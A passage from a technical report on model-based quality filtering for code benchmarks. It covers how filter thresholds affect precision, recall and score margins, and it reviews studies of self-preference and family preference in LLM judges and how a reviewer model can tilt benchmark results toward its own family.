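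In the terms that apply to a kept set, the prompts look like this:

| Prompt | Tasks removed | Precision of the kept set | Recall of clear tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 62% | 100% |
| With solution and tests (chosen) | 5% | 64% | 99% |
| Adapted instructions | 12% | 67% | 95% |
| With extra advice | 23% | 70% | 87% |

So the team chose the most lenient of the three prompts. This makes sense if discarding a clear task is a serious loss, and each of these tasks comes with a test environment that took work to build. The dataset is also meant for training, and having more than a third of the tasks unclear would be a more serious problem in a benchmark.

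The true share is probably lower, because the team labeled a task underspecified if even one of its three human raters gave it a 2 or 3. If each rater wrongly gave a 2 or 3 to 10% of clear tasks, independently of the others, 27% of clear tasks would be mislabeled. Some of the tasks labeled underspecified that the model let through may therefore have been clear.

The final pipeline is stricter than a single model because an objection from any one of its three models removes a task. This helps to explain why it removed 20% of tasks rather than 5%. The paper also reports a test of "consensus" between three models, which had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of only 0.06, compared with a recall of 0.22 for a single model with the same prompt. If one objection were enough, adding models could hardly lower recall, so the test apparently removed tasks only when all three models objected. If so, its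 figures don't apply to the pipeline's rule.

The earlier *SWE-rebench* had trouble with the same judgement. Its specially trained model labelled clarity correctly in 79% of 413 test examples, while always choosing the more common label would have been right 80% of the time. The team published these labels as extra information, which was safer than filtering by them.

### What a strict threshold removes

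Recall measures the share of good projects a filter keeps, but it also matters which kinds of project the filter loses. Suppose the reviewer model puts good research programs one row lower in the invented table than equally good web libraries. At a threshold of 7, the filter keeps 80% of the good libraries and 50% of the good research programs. At 8, it keeps 50% and 20%. At 9, it keeps 20% of the libraries and none of the research programs. The model's bias is the same at every threshold, but as the threshold rises, research programs make up a smaller share of the good projects kept.

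Some benchmark builders exclude untidy projects on purpose. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* left out projects with incomplete documentation or no clear module structure, to test models on production-quality software. Yet about half of the company repositories catalogued in CIDR have no README. A benchmark built to such standards therefore measures how well models work on tidy code, not on company code in general.

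Filtering can remove difficult work in the same way. For its benchmark of 294 tasks, *SWE-rebench* kept only tasks that a model rated as easy or moderately difficult and whose solutions changed no more than three files and 500 words. These limits suited the models of 2025, but the scores are weak evidence of how well models handle large changes.

A strict filter may also remove hard tasks by mistake, because hard and flawed tasks both have low solve rates. In *SWE-rebench V2*, a model sorted tasks into clean ones and ones with a likely defect, such as tests that expect a name the description never mentions. With three attempts per task, a Gemini model solved 34% of the clean tasks in a sample and 4% of the suspect ones. The code changes in the two groups were similar in size. Real defects would explain the gap, but so would a sorting model that tends to flag tasks that are merely difficult,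 and someone would have to read the tasks to tell which explanation is right.

Requiring a minimum score on every criterion can remove many tasks even if the failure rate on each criterion is fairly low. *DSEffi-Bench* used GPT-5.4 to score each task from 1 to 3 on four criteria, such as the clarity of the description, and dropped any task that scored 1 on any of them. This step left 2,301 tasks from 4,360 posts, or 53%. If 15% of tasks failed each criterion, independently of the others, only 52% would pass all four.

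Filtering training data has led to similar losses. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) compared a quality filter for web text with a method that selects for variety, each keeping 40% of the pool. The model trained on the quality-filtered text scored higher on general tasks (50.5% against 49.7%). But the filter had discarded much of the text related to code, and the model was worse at predicting code. Adding a separate collection of code to both training sets did not close the gap.

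*daVinci-LLM* (2026) tested a filter modelled on *Seed-Coder*'s and found that it helped more with basic programming tasks than with advanced ones. This may be partly because a rubric for tidy, readable code barely measures whether the code solves a hard problem.

A strict threshold also leaves fewer items. Suppose each kept project becomes one benchmark task, and no model can solve the bad ones. Model A solves 60% of the good tasks and model B solves 50%. If the two results are independent, the benchmark would show this:

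| Threshold | Model A | Model B | Gap in points | Margin of error on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and up | 37.9% | 31.6% | 6.3 | ±6.8 |
| 8 and up | 48.6% | 40.5% | 8.1 | ±10.1 |
| 9 and up | 53.7% | 44.8% | 9.0 | ±16.9 |

A stricter threshold removes bad tasks, which widens the gap between the models' scores, but it also removes good tasks, which widens the margin of error faster. The most lenient threshold therefore comes closest to showing that A is better, even though 37% of the tasks it admits are useless. This holds only if the bad tasks affect all models equally. If a faulty test accepts wrong answers from one model more often than from another, adding more tasks like it won't help.

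### Comparing the selected tasks with the rejected ones

A team can find out what its filter has done by comparing the two groups. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, did so for a benchmark that rewrites existing tasks in the style of real requests to coding assistants. They started with 1,229 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro and selected 381:

| | Selected | Excluded |
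|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 381 | 848 |
| Solved by DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 63.0% |
| Average lines changed by the reference solution | 134 | 94 |
| Effective number of repositories | 13.9 | 11.0 |

The effective number of repositories measures how evenly the tasks are spread across repositories. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each repository's share of the tasks, so ten repositories with equal shares give 10, and the figure is lower if a few of them dominate. The web framework Django supplied 22.5% of the excluded tasks, while no repository supplied more than 12.3% of the selected ones.

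Kim and colleagues checked whether their selection favoured easy tasks and found that it favoured harder ones, partly because half of the selected tasks ask for new features, compared with 23% of the excluded ones. Features need longer solutions than bug fixes and are harder to get right. If the selected tasks had the same mix of task types as the excluded ones, DeepSeek would solve about 57% of them and the average solution would be about 106 lines long. The mix therefore accounts for most of the difference in length and about a third of the difference in difficulty.

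This is weak evidence about model-based quality filters, because a model removed only 22 tasks. Most of the other removed tasks were excluded because their descriptions lacked a required type of information, such as the reason for a requested feature. But the check would work for any filter and needs only one model's results on both groups.

The study also shows how much carefully selected tasks can differ from ordinary use. In 88% of 718 real requests to coding assistants, the user stated the problem with little or no further information, compared with 7% of the benchmark tasks. When Kim and colleagues rewrote the selected tasks to resemble real requests, seven models solved 6.4 percentage points fewer of them on average, and some models changed places in the ranking. A filter that rewards complete, well-written descriptions makes a benchmark less like these requests, even if each selection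 decision looks sensible.

### Reporting results at several thresholds

Since no threshold is clearly right, a benchmark report should show whether its conclusions depend on the chosen threshold. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) did this when it classified language models by how closely their judgements resembled those of people. The top group contained 18 models with the strictest of four cut-offs, 27 with the paper's chosen cut-off, and 33 with the loosest.

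Builders of a code benchmark can compare several thresholds with little extra work if they store every project's score. They can run the models under test once on all projects that scored 7 or higher, then recalculate the results for those that scored at least 8 and at least 9. They should report the number of tasks and the margin of error with each result, because rankings will shift somewhat by chance as the set shrinks. They should also name their main threshold before they see any results, so that they can't choose the one that suits a favoured model.

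If model A leads at every threshold, the choice of threshold hardly matters. If it leads only at 9 and up, someone should read the projects that scored 7 and 8, where model B must have done better. Those projects may be faulty, or they may be good ones that the reviewer model underrated. If they are good, the lower threshold gives the fairer comparison.

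## Why a judge favours models of its own family

Nearly all research on self-preference and family preference concerns models that grade or compare answers, not models that filter projects.

A judge that prefers its own answers isn't necessarily biased, because its answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison in which Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time. A panel of three models from other developers preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so by that standard Qwen slightly underrated itself. Comparing Qwen's judgments only with Llama's would have suggested that Qwen favours itself, because Llama chose Qwen's answers only 50.0% of the time.

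To separate a judge's bias from differences in quality, researchers need a standard that doesn't come from that judge. They have used answers that a program can check, human ratings, and other judges' verdicts on the same answers.

### Answers that a program can check

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and MBPP+, which is the MBPP programming problems with more thorough tests. Each of eleven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents. The informative cases are those where exactly one answer was correct.

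Judges that wrote better code were also better at choosing between programs (correlation 0.90), and they chose their own programs more often. Most of this self-preference was justified. When the largest Qwen and Llama models preferred their own answer in the informative cases, that choice was correct 81% to 89% of the time on code and knowledge questions, and over 95% of the time on mathematics.

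The judges did much worse on problems they had failed themselves. When a large judge's own program was wrong and the opponent's was right, the judge chose its own in roughly 50% to 75% of cases. In the same situation on mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer 86% of the time.

Both results can hold at once. Suppose that in 100 comparisons, only the judge's own answer is right in 80 and only the opponent's is right in 20. If the judge chooses its own answer in 76 of the 80 and 12 of the 20, then 76 of its 88 votes for itself (86%) are correct. But it still favours itself in 60% of the cases where its own answer is wrong.

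In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) doubt that even this harmful part is mostly self-preference. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may also fail to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. They therefore repeated each comparison, replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem. They count only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

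Over 37,448 comparisons from reruns of four earlier studies, just 10.4% of the self-preference measured the old way exceeded this control. These are some of the results on MBPP+:

| Judge | Probability of choosing its own wrong program | Excess over another model's wrong program, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15.3% | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.8% | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.7% | 9.0 |
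| Gemma-2-27B | 41.0% | 8.4 |

The control removes most, but not all, of the apparent bias on code. Across all 11 judges, the average probability of choosing their own wrong program was 33%, and the average excess was 4 points. The excess was statistically significant for seven judges. The control also changes which judges look most biased. Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest raw probabilities but the largest excess, although that result rests on only 45 failed problems.

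This experiment isolates a judge's preference for its own answer, which is narrower than a preference for its family. If some of the substitute answers came from other models in the judge's family, subtracting them would also remove some of the family preference.

The two studies also disagree about whether reasoning first reduces this bias. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less when they reasoned at length before judging. Roytburg and colleagues, with the control in place, found no consistent benefit from reasoning, and Qwen models seemed to favour themselves more.

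### Human ratings as the reference

Code quality has no test suite, so a study of quality scores needs some other reference. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, mostly questions and articles to summarise. Three trained people rated each answer on criteria such as completeness and faithfulness to the source, and the same nine models then rated all the answers. The analysis explains each model's rating like this, with a further adjustment for the criterion:

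judge's score = severity + sensitivity × human score + own bonus + family bonus + error

Judges differ in severity and sensitivity, so a lenient judge doesn't count as biased. One bonus applies only to answers the judge wrote itself, and a separate family bonus applies only to answers written by other models in its family.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings would predict. GPT and Claude judges also overrated other models in their own families. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, overrated both Claude 3 Sonnet and the older Claude v2. The Llama and Mistral judges showed no family bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, mainly by scoring them too low on faithfulness.

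The bonuses were small. Most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, and the self-bias was around 0.02, equivalent to 0.2 points on a scale with a range of 10. A difference of that size can change the order of closely matched models in a ranking, but in a filter it would matter mainly for projects close to the threshold.

Errors in the human ratings could inflate these estimates. If the raters miss part of what makes an answer good, the regression may count that part as bonus. Spiliopoulou and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, replacing the human ratings with scores from judges outside each family, and got similar results.

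Models may also share preferences that people lack, such as one for long answers. A judge that writes long answers would then seem to favour itself. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, corrects for this by measuring how much more often a judge prefers a related model's answers than people do, then subtracting the same figure for six control judges. The result was still positive for most pairs of judge and related model.

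### Along the row or down the column

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, compared several judges on the same answers. They used four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from every family compared the answers of all six possible pairs of families, in both orders:

194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges = 9,312 judgements

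No model judged its own answers, so any bias towards a judge's own family had to favour other models in that family. An answer scored 1 if it won in both presentation orders, 0 if it lost in both, and 0.5 if the result changed with the order. The average scores form a grid with a row for each judge and a column for each model family.

One way to look for bias is to read along a judge's row and compare its support for its own family with its support for the other three. The alternative is to read down a family's column and compare the support it gets from its own judge with the support it gets from the other three judges. The two methods give very different answers:

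| Family | Support from its own judge | That judge's average for other families | Difference along the row | Other judges' average for this family | Difference down the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 46.0% | +16.0 | 54.4% | +7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 48.6% | +5.6 | 50.9% | +3.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 48.6% | +5.7 | 45.9% | +8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 50.1% | −0.4 | 42.1% | +7.6 |

(The Llama difference of 3.4 comes from unrounded figures.)

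Qwen's answers were the strongest in the experiment, and even the other three judges preferred them more often than not. This may partly explain why the Qwen judge looks heavily biased when we compare only its own support for each family. The Yi judge looks fair by the same comparison because it gave its own family about average support, but Yi's answers were the weakest, and no other judge gave them nearly as much.

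A little algebra shows why the row misleads. Suppose a judge's support for a family depends on b, the general strength of that family's answers, and g, the extra support from this particular judge:

support = 0.5 + b + g

The four values of b add up to zero, because one family can only win if another loses. The other three families therefore have an average strength of −b/3, and the gap between a family and the rest is b + b/3, or 4/3 × b. The values of g also add up to zero along every row and column, so the same step gives:

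difference along the row = 4/3 × (b + g)

difference down the column = 4/3 × g

Within a column, the family stays the same and only the judge changes, so b cancels out. Qwen's strength accounts for 8.4 of the 16.0 points along the row. Yi's weakness takes away 8.0 points, which hides the bias completely.

The average difference down the columns is 6.7 points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Judges therefore favour their relatives more than other judges do, but this doesn't establish which judges are right. A judge might detect real merits in its relatives' answers that the others miss. To check this, Awuni and colleagues had two human annotators compare 400 of the pairs without knowing which models wrote the answers. Adding the human verdicts to the analysis left the family effect almost unchanged. The check is coarse, because the annotators agreed on only 266 of the 400 pairs.

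The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The effect falls to 4.6 points with smaller judges and to 3.7 without the Qwen judge. In 55% of cases, swapping the order of the answers changed the winner. Those cases count as ties, which hides any family preference in them. Where the winner stayed the same, the effect was 21 points, but those cases are not a representative sample. These figures come from comparing pairs of answers, while a filter usually scores one project at a time, so they don't convert into points on its scale.

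The models date from 2024, the prompts were general English chat requests, and the experiment included no closed models, no code and no filtering.

### Newer models

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, most of them newer, and found that the bias had no common direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first scored every answer, so that each judge's own answer could be paired with another model's answer that had nearly the same score. The judge then chose between the two. The baseline was how often the judge picked a given answer when both came from other models.

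Eight models favoured their own answers and nine were biased against them. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. DeepSeek-V3.2 clearly favoured itself but an earlier DeepSeek-V3 model hardly did, so a result for one model doesn't necessarily hold for the rest of its family.

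This method compares the scores one judge gives to different models, using scores from GPT-5 and Gemini to control for quality. If most judges score LongCat's style higher than GPT-5 and Gemini do, LongCat will appear biased towards itself even if it only shares that general preference. Only three of the 100 prompts asked for code, too few to draw conclusions about programming.

Two other studies from 2026 compare how different judges grade the same answers. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate, it found that judges were modestly less likely to call an answer unacceptable when it came from their own family. Judging whether an answer is acceptable is closer to a filter's decision to keep or reject a project than choosing between two answers is.

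In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges each ranked eight answers to medical questions. On average, judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. One of the two was always the judge's own answer, so self-preference may explain some or all of the gap.

### Predictable text

The leading explanation is that a judge favours text that is familiar to it. A text is more predictable to a model when the model assigns higher probabilities to its tokens. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* reported a significant self-preference in GPT-4. According to *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), which summarises that line of work, judges give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it.

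Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable the first 400 characters of every answer were to the judge. The judge gave the typical token a probability of about 50% when a model from its own family had written the answer and about 25% when a model from another family had. The researchers then added predictability to a regression that already controlled for quality, style and length. This reduced the own-family advantage in the odds of winning the judge's support from 35% to 12%. The corresponding coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

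That doesn't prove that predictability causes 61% of the bias. Models in the same family learn from similar data, which could make their text predictable to one another and also lead them to favour the same kinds of answers. Predictable text may also be better in ways that the controls miss. And in this type of regression, adding a variable can change a coefficient for purely mathematical reasons. A direct test would make answers more or less predictable without changing their quality, then check whether the verdicts changed.

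Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same lively style. Before the rewriting, Llama-3.1-8B chose its own answers 18.7 points more often than the panel of outside models did. The gap fell to 7.2 points afterwards, and for Llama-3.1-70B it fell from 3.3 points to 1.4. The rewriting changed both the style and the predictability of the answers, so the result doesn't show which one explains the bias. But it suggests that much of the bias depends on how an answer is written rather than on its content.

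### Relatives from another developer

Many developers train new models partly on answers written by stronger ones, so style can pass from one developer's model to another's. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge favours such a "student" model when the judge is related to the model that wrote the answers, which is the effect named in the title.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. A separate copy of Mistral 7B, the student, was trained on each of these teachers' answers. The three teachers then judged the students against one another. For each pair of students, the leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate across the two teachers. This measure too holds the answers fixed and changes the judge. If a student wins 61.8% of comparisons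 when its own teacher judges and 38.2% when the other teacher does, its average is 50%. Its win rate with its own teacher is 11.8 points higher, which is 23.6% of that average, so the score is 23.6%.

That was the actual score for the students of GPT-4o and Gemini. The effect shrank as the link between the judge and the writer of the training data became weaker:

| Link between the judge and the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
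|---|---|
| They are the same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

An indirect link through training data therefore had a larger effect than a shared developer. In this experiment, some of Mistral's models were the most closely related to GPT-4o, even though they are not GPT models. The leakage also rose with the share of training data that came from the related model, with no clear level below which it disappeared.

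The effect did not appear between the students of GPT-4o and Llama, where the score was about zero (−0.1%). This may be because the two models have similar preferences and so rate each other's students much like their own. The score only measures differences between judges, so it can't detect a preference that both share.

The judges couldn't reliably identify their own students' answers. A small classifier trained for the task identified the right student out of three 82% of the time, so the answers carried traces of their teachers. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Programming and writing were among the question types with more leakage, and mathematics had the least.

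How the student learns also affects the leakage score. In one variation, which resembles filtering, the related model wrote no answers and only marked the better of two for the student to learn from, and the score was 5.2%. A model that selects training data can apparently pass on some of its preferences, but much less than one that writes the data.

Evidence from real leaderboards is weaker. GPT-4 is the judge on AlpacaEval, while people vote on LMArena. Li, Sun and colleagues found that three Vicuna models, open models trained on ChatGPT conversations, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than on LMArena. GPT-4 itself ranked one place higher. These shifts are small, they cover very few models, and the two leaderboards differ in more than their judges.

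The developer's name is a poor guide to whether a reviewer model and a model under test are related. ByteDance built the small scorer in *Seed-Coder*, for instance, but trained it on code-quality scores from DeepSeek-V2-Chat. Training data would be a better guide, but most developers don't disclose it.

### Tests on code

Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, tested self-preference on short Python solutions to MBPP problems. Each judge chose the better of two unlabelled solutions, its own and another model's, and judges that had written neither chose between the same two. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked its own solution over DeepSeek's in 75.2% of pairs, while other judges picked Haiku's in 63% to 64%. Other judges therefore shared most of Haiku's preference, and about 11 percentage points were specific to Haiku. This was the only clear case of self-preference in the four pairings tested.

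They then removed comments and type annotations from the solutions, renamed the local variables and made the formatting uniform. The programs passed as many tests as before, but Haiku's extra preference for its own solutions disappeared. The judges had instructions to put correctness first and disregard comments and formatting, so such instructions are not enough to prevent the bias.

The models were also poor at recognising their own code. When they were given one solution and asked whether they had written it, their accuracy was between 49% and 58%, where guessing would give 50%. When they were given two, most tended to pick the longer, better-documented one as their own, even if it wasn't.

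This is a particular problem for quality filters. A team that only wants to know whether code is correct can remove the comments and names before the judge reads it. But a rubric like *Seed-Coder*'s gives credit for those features, so removing them would also remove part of what the filter is supposed to measure.

An earlier study, *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025), had eight models judge whether 2,686 Java and Python functions were correct. The functions were written by the same eight models and by human developers, and tests determined which were correct. GPT-4 Turbo, the best judge, slightly overrated its own functions. But its verdicts agreed only weakly with the tests, with a kappa of 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. The study also measured bias by comparing the scores each judge gave to code from different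 sources, and a model that writes better code can look biased on that measure.

There is even less evidence on whether models rate AI-written code above equally good human code. The human functions in that experiment were reference solutions that all passed their tests, so a fair comparison would include only AI-written functions that passed too. For text, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* found that models prefer model-written passages in general, with no detectable extra preference for their own. If the same is true of code, a filter would favour AI-written projects whichever company's model wrote them, and projects from its own family would get little extra advantage.

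None of these studies had models score the quality of whole human-written and AI-written projects that human reviewers considered equally good, so the size of family preference in a code-quality filter is unknown. The closest evidence, from short Python programs, suggests a modest effect that varies between models and depends heavily on style.

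## How a filter can tilt a benchmark towards the reviewer's family

A reviewer model that only picks tasks tilts the benchmark towards a model from its own family only if it keeps more of the tasks on which that model outperforms its competitors. The reviewer isn't shown the tested models' answers, so overrating code from its own family doesn't by itself raise that family's scores.

### When the choice of tasks changes the gap

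Take two models under test, A and B, where A belongs to the reviewer model's family. For each task, let d be A's chance of solving it minus B's chance. The average of d over the whole pool is the gap between the two models before filtering, and its average over the kept tasks is the gap on the benchmark. The filter changes the gap by exactly this amount:

change in gap = Cov(kept, d) / P(kept)

P(kept) is the share of the pool that the filter keeps. Cov(kept, d) is the *covariance* between being kept and d. It is positive if the filter tends to keep tasks that suit A more than average, negative if it tends to drop them, and zero if keeping a task is unrelated to d. The formula follows from the definition of covariance. If "kept" is 1 for a kept task and 0 for a rejected one, the covariance is the average of kept × d minus P(kept) times the average of d. Dividing by P(kept) gives the average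 of d over the kept tasks minus its average over the pool.

Suppose half of the pool is of type X and half of type Y:

| Type of task | Share of the pool | Chance of being kept | Share of the kept set | A solves | B solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 60% | 60% | 70% | 50% |
| Y | 50% | 40% | 40% | 50% | 70% |

Both models solve 60% of the whole pool. On the kept set, A solves 62% and B solves 58%, a gap of 4 points. The covariance is 0.02 and the filter keeps half of the pool, so the formula gives the same gap, 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04.

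A preference for easy tasks doesn't necessarily have this effect. If A solved 80% of type X and 50% of type Y, and B solved 75% and 45%, the same filter would raise both scores by 3 points and leave A's lead at 5. A reviewer model can score short, tidy or familiar projects much higher without tilting the comparison, as long as those projects are equally easier for all the tested models.

The filter's bias is only the part of the change in the gap that selecting projects by human label would not have produced. If human reviewers would also keep 60% of type X and 40% of type Y, because more of the type X projects are good, then 62% against 58% is the correct result for a benchmark of good projects.

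Strict thresholds make a tilt worse. If the reviewer's scores follow a bell curve and d rises in a straight line with the score, then:

change in gap = r × s × i

Here r is the correlation between score and d, s is the standard deviation of d (its typical spread between tasks), and i depends on what fraction of the pool the filter keeps. The value of i is 0.80 for the top half, 1.40 for the top fifth and 1.75 for the top tenth. With a weak correlation of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 30 points, the filter moves the gap by 2.4 points if it keeps the top half and by 5.3 points if it keeps the top tenth.

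Tilts of this size are hard to detect in the final scores. If the two models' results are independent, a benchmark needs about 1,150 tasks before the gap between scores of 62% and 58% exceeds the margin of error. With 100 tasks, the margin is nearly 14 points either way. Adding tasks reduces this margin, but it doesn't reduce the tilt if the new tasks come through the same filter.

### Four routes to a relative's score

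The benchmark can tilt most directly if the reviewer model also grades the answers. Any family preference it has as a judge, like the one Spiliopoulou and colleagues found in GPT and Claude models, can then affect every task, whichever tasks the filter selects. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) shows how much using one model for two jobs can distort a result. The researchers took the search systems entered in a 2024 competition and re-sorted each system's results with Umbrela, a tool that uses a language model to judge whether a document is relevant. Human assessors confirmed that this improved the results. But when Umbrela also did the grading, it disagreed with the human assessors about which of two systems was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice as often as for the original systems. Twelve systems scored over 0.95 out of 1 when Umbrela graded them, but 0.68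 to 0.72 when people did. The grader in that experiment was part of the tested systems, which is a closer tie than a shared developer, so the figures are an upper end rather than a forecast for code benchmarks.

The other routes all work through the covariance. One is that the reviewer's own family may have written some of the candidates, since public repositories now contain a lot of AI-written code. This tilts the benchmark only if the reviewer keeps those candidates more often than equally good ones, and models from its family have a larger advantage on them than on other tasks. The two effects multiply, so the tilt can be very small. Suppose the family wrote 20% of the candidates, the filter keeps 60% of those and 50% of the rest, and the family's advantage is 5 points larger on the candidates it wrote. The family's share rises from 20% of the candidates to 23% of the kept set, which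 adds only 0.15 points to its average advantage.

A reviewer model may also give higher scores to code that it finds easy to follow, and related models may find the same code easy. This matters most when the reviewer misreads good code and rejects it. For example, models A and B might each be able to solve 60 of 100 good tasks. The reviewer misunderstands the code in 10 of the tasks and rejects them. A, which is related to the reviewer, would have been confused by the same code and solved only 1 of those 10, while B would have solved 5. On the remaining 90 tasks, A solves 59 (66%) and B solves 55 (61%). Jin and Chen found that models do reject a lot of correct code, but it is less clear how often related models are confused by the same projects.

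Finally, a benchmark may compare each answer with the project's own code. If the reviewer model prefers projects with long comments and type annotations, and other models in its family write that way too, their answers will resemble the reference code more closely than equally correct answers from models outside the family. Tests that only run the code mostly prevent this, but a test can require a function name or an output format that isn't in the task description, and a model whose habits match the original author's is more likely to guess it.

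### Benchmarks that a model writes itself

Most of the evidence of a tilt comes from benchmarks whose items a model wrote, which is a stronger intervention than filtering. In the calculation above, filtering raised the family's share of the benchmark by 3 percentage points, while a model that writes every item raises it to 100%.

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each build translation benchmarks. For every language, each model wrote 200 texts, all three translated them, and the model that wrote the texts graded the translations. The researchers ranked the three translations of each text and measured how many places higher a model ranked on its own benchmark than on the other two.

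When the models translated into English from four languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, Gemini's advantage on its own benchmark was 0.26 places, GPT-4.1's was 0.29 and Claude's was 0.55. To separate the effect of writing the texts from that of grading the translations, the team replaced the grader with an independent translation metric. The advantage from writing alone was 0.12 places for Gemini, 0.24 for GPT-4.1 and 0.09 for Claude. When the models only graded translations of texts written by people, their self-preference was between 0.30 and 0.44 places, so grading contributed more than writing. The two effects aren't additive, though, since GPT-4.1 favoured itself more when it only graded than when it did both.

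The advantage nearly vanished when the models wrote texts in English and translated them into Bemba or Aymara. Xu and colleagues attribute the advantage to repetitive writing in languages the models handle poorly. About 22% of Gemini's texts in Bemba and Aymara kept repeating the same phrases, and a model translated its own repetitive texts better than its rivals did. In a second experiment with chat requests in English and Korean, Gemini and Claude ranked themselves within 0.07 places of where the other models ranked them. GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 places higher than the others did, the same as with requests in Bemba. Models are trained on far more Python than Aymara, so a code benchmark in a popular programming language is probably closer to the English case.

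One part of this study comes close to filtering. From each model's 200 texts, the team picked the 50 most similar to the model's other texts and the 50 least similar, then graded the translations with the independent metric. Switching from the most similar texts to the least similar reduced Gemini's advantage from 0.24 to 0.17 places and GPT-4.1's from 0.30 to 0.20, while Claude's advantage of 0.21 became a disadvantage of 0.05. The translators and the metric stayed the same, so selection alone changed the result. But the pools contained only the models' own texts, and such an effect can be largest in pools like that.

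Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, looked for the cause of a similar advantage. Seven models wrote benchmarks in mathematics and in language understanding. They divided each model's score by the average score of all seven. This ratio was higher on the model's own benchmark than on one made by people, by 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. A model with an average score on the human benchmark would therefore score about 10% above average on its own mathematics benchmark.

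They then let each model control one ingredient at a time:

| What came from the tested model | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |

(The parts don't add up to the totals because the team measured each one separately.)

The answer key mattered most, because a model that puts a wrong answer in the key tends to give the same wrong answer in the test. A filter doesn't write the key, so the nearest equivalent to its role is the choice of questions, which had roughly a quarter of the effect of the answer key in mathematics and a seventh in language understanding. Even that comparison likely overstates how much a filter tilts the benchmark, since the models were inventing questions and not choosing from existing ones. For this measurement, another model, OpenAI's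 o3-mini, stood in for the human annotators.

A code filter can partly recreate the answer-key problem if it drops tasks whose reference solution the reviewer model marks as wrong. This improves the benchmark when the reviewer is right, but each mistaken rejection removes a correct reference, so the remaining references agree with the reviewer's mistakes more often than before.

### Null results on model-written items

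Several other studies looked for an advantage on items from a model's own family and didn't find one. *SemVerBench* (2026) tests whether models understand version constraints, the rules that determine which releases of a software library a project accepts. It compared each model's accuracy on 60 items proposed by its own family with its accuracy on 120 proposed by other families. GPT-4.1 did 10 points better on its family's items, which chance could explain (p ≈ 0.10), and Claude models did about 3 points better. Only Gemini showed a significant difference, and it did worse on its own family's items (70.0% correct) than on the others (83.9%).

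With so few items, the margin of error on such a difference is about 11 points, so the test could easily miss a 5-point advantage. The test also compares scores on different items. If Gemini happened to write the hardest questions, every model would score lower on them, and Gemini's result would not show whether family made a difference.

*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) has the opposite weakness, because all the models answered the same questions but differ in strength. Models from four families each generated a benchmark in which the task is to find the part of a text that doesn't belong. For each benchmark, the study subtracted the average accuracy of other families' models from that of the generator's own family. The difference was −0.5 points for GPT, −0.2 for Gemini and 2.0 for Claude, and no family had the best model on its own benchmark. However, a weak family with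 a real advantage on its own questions could still show a difference of zero, just as the weak Yi models looked unbiased when Awuni and colleagues compared results along the judge's row.

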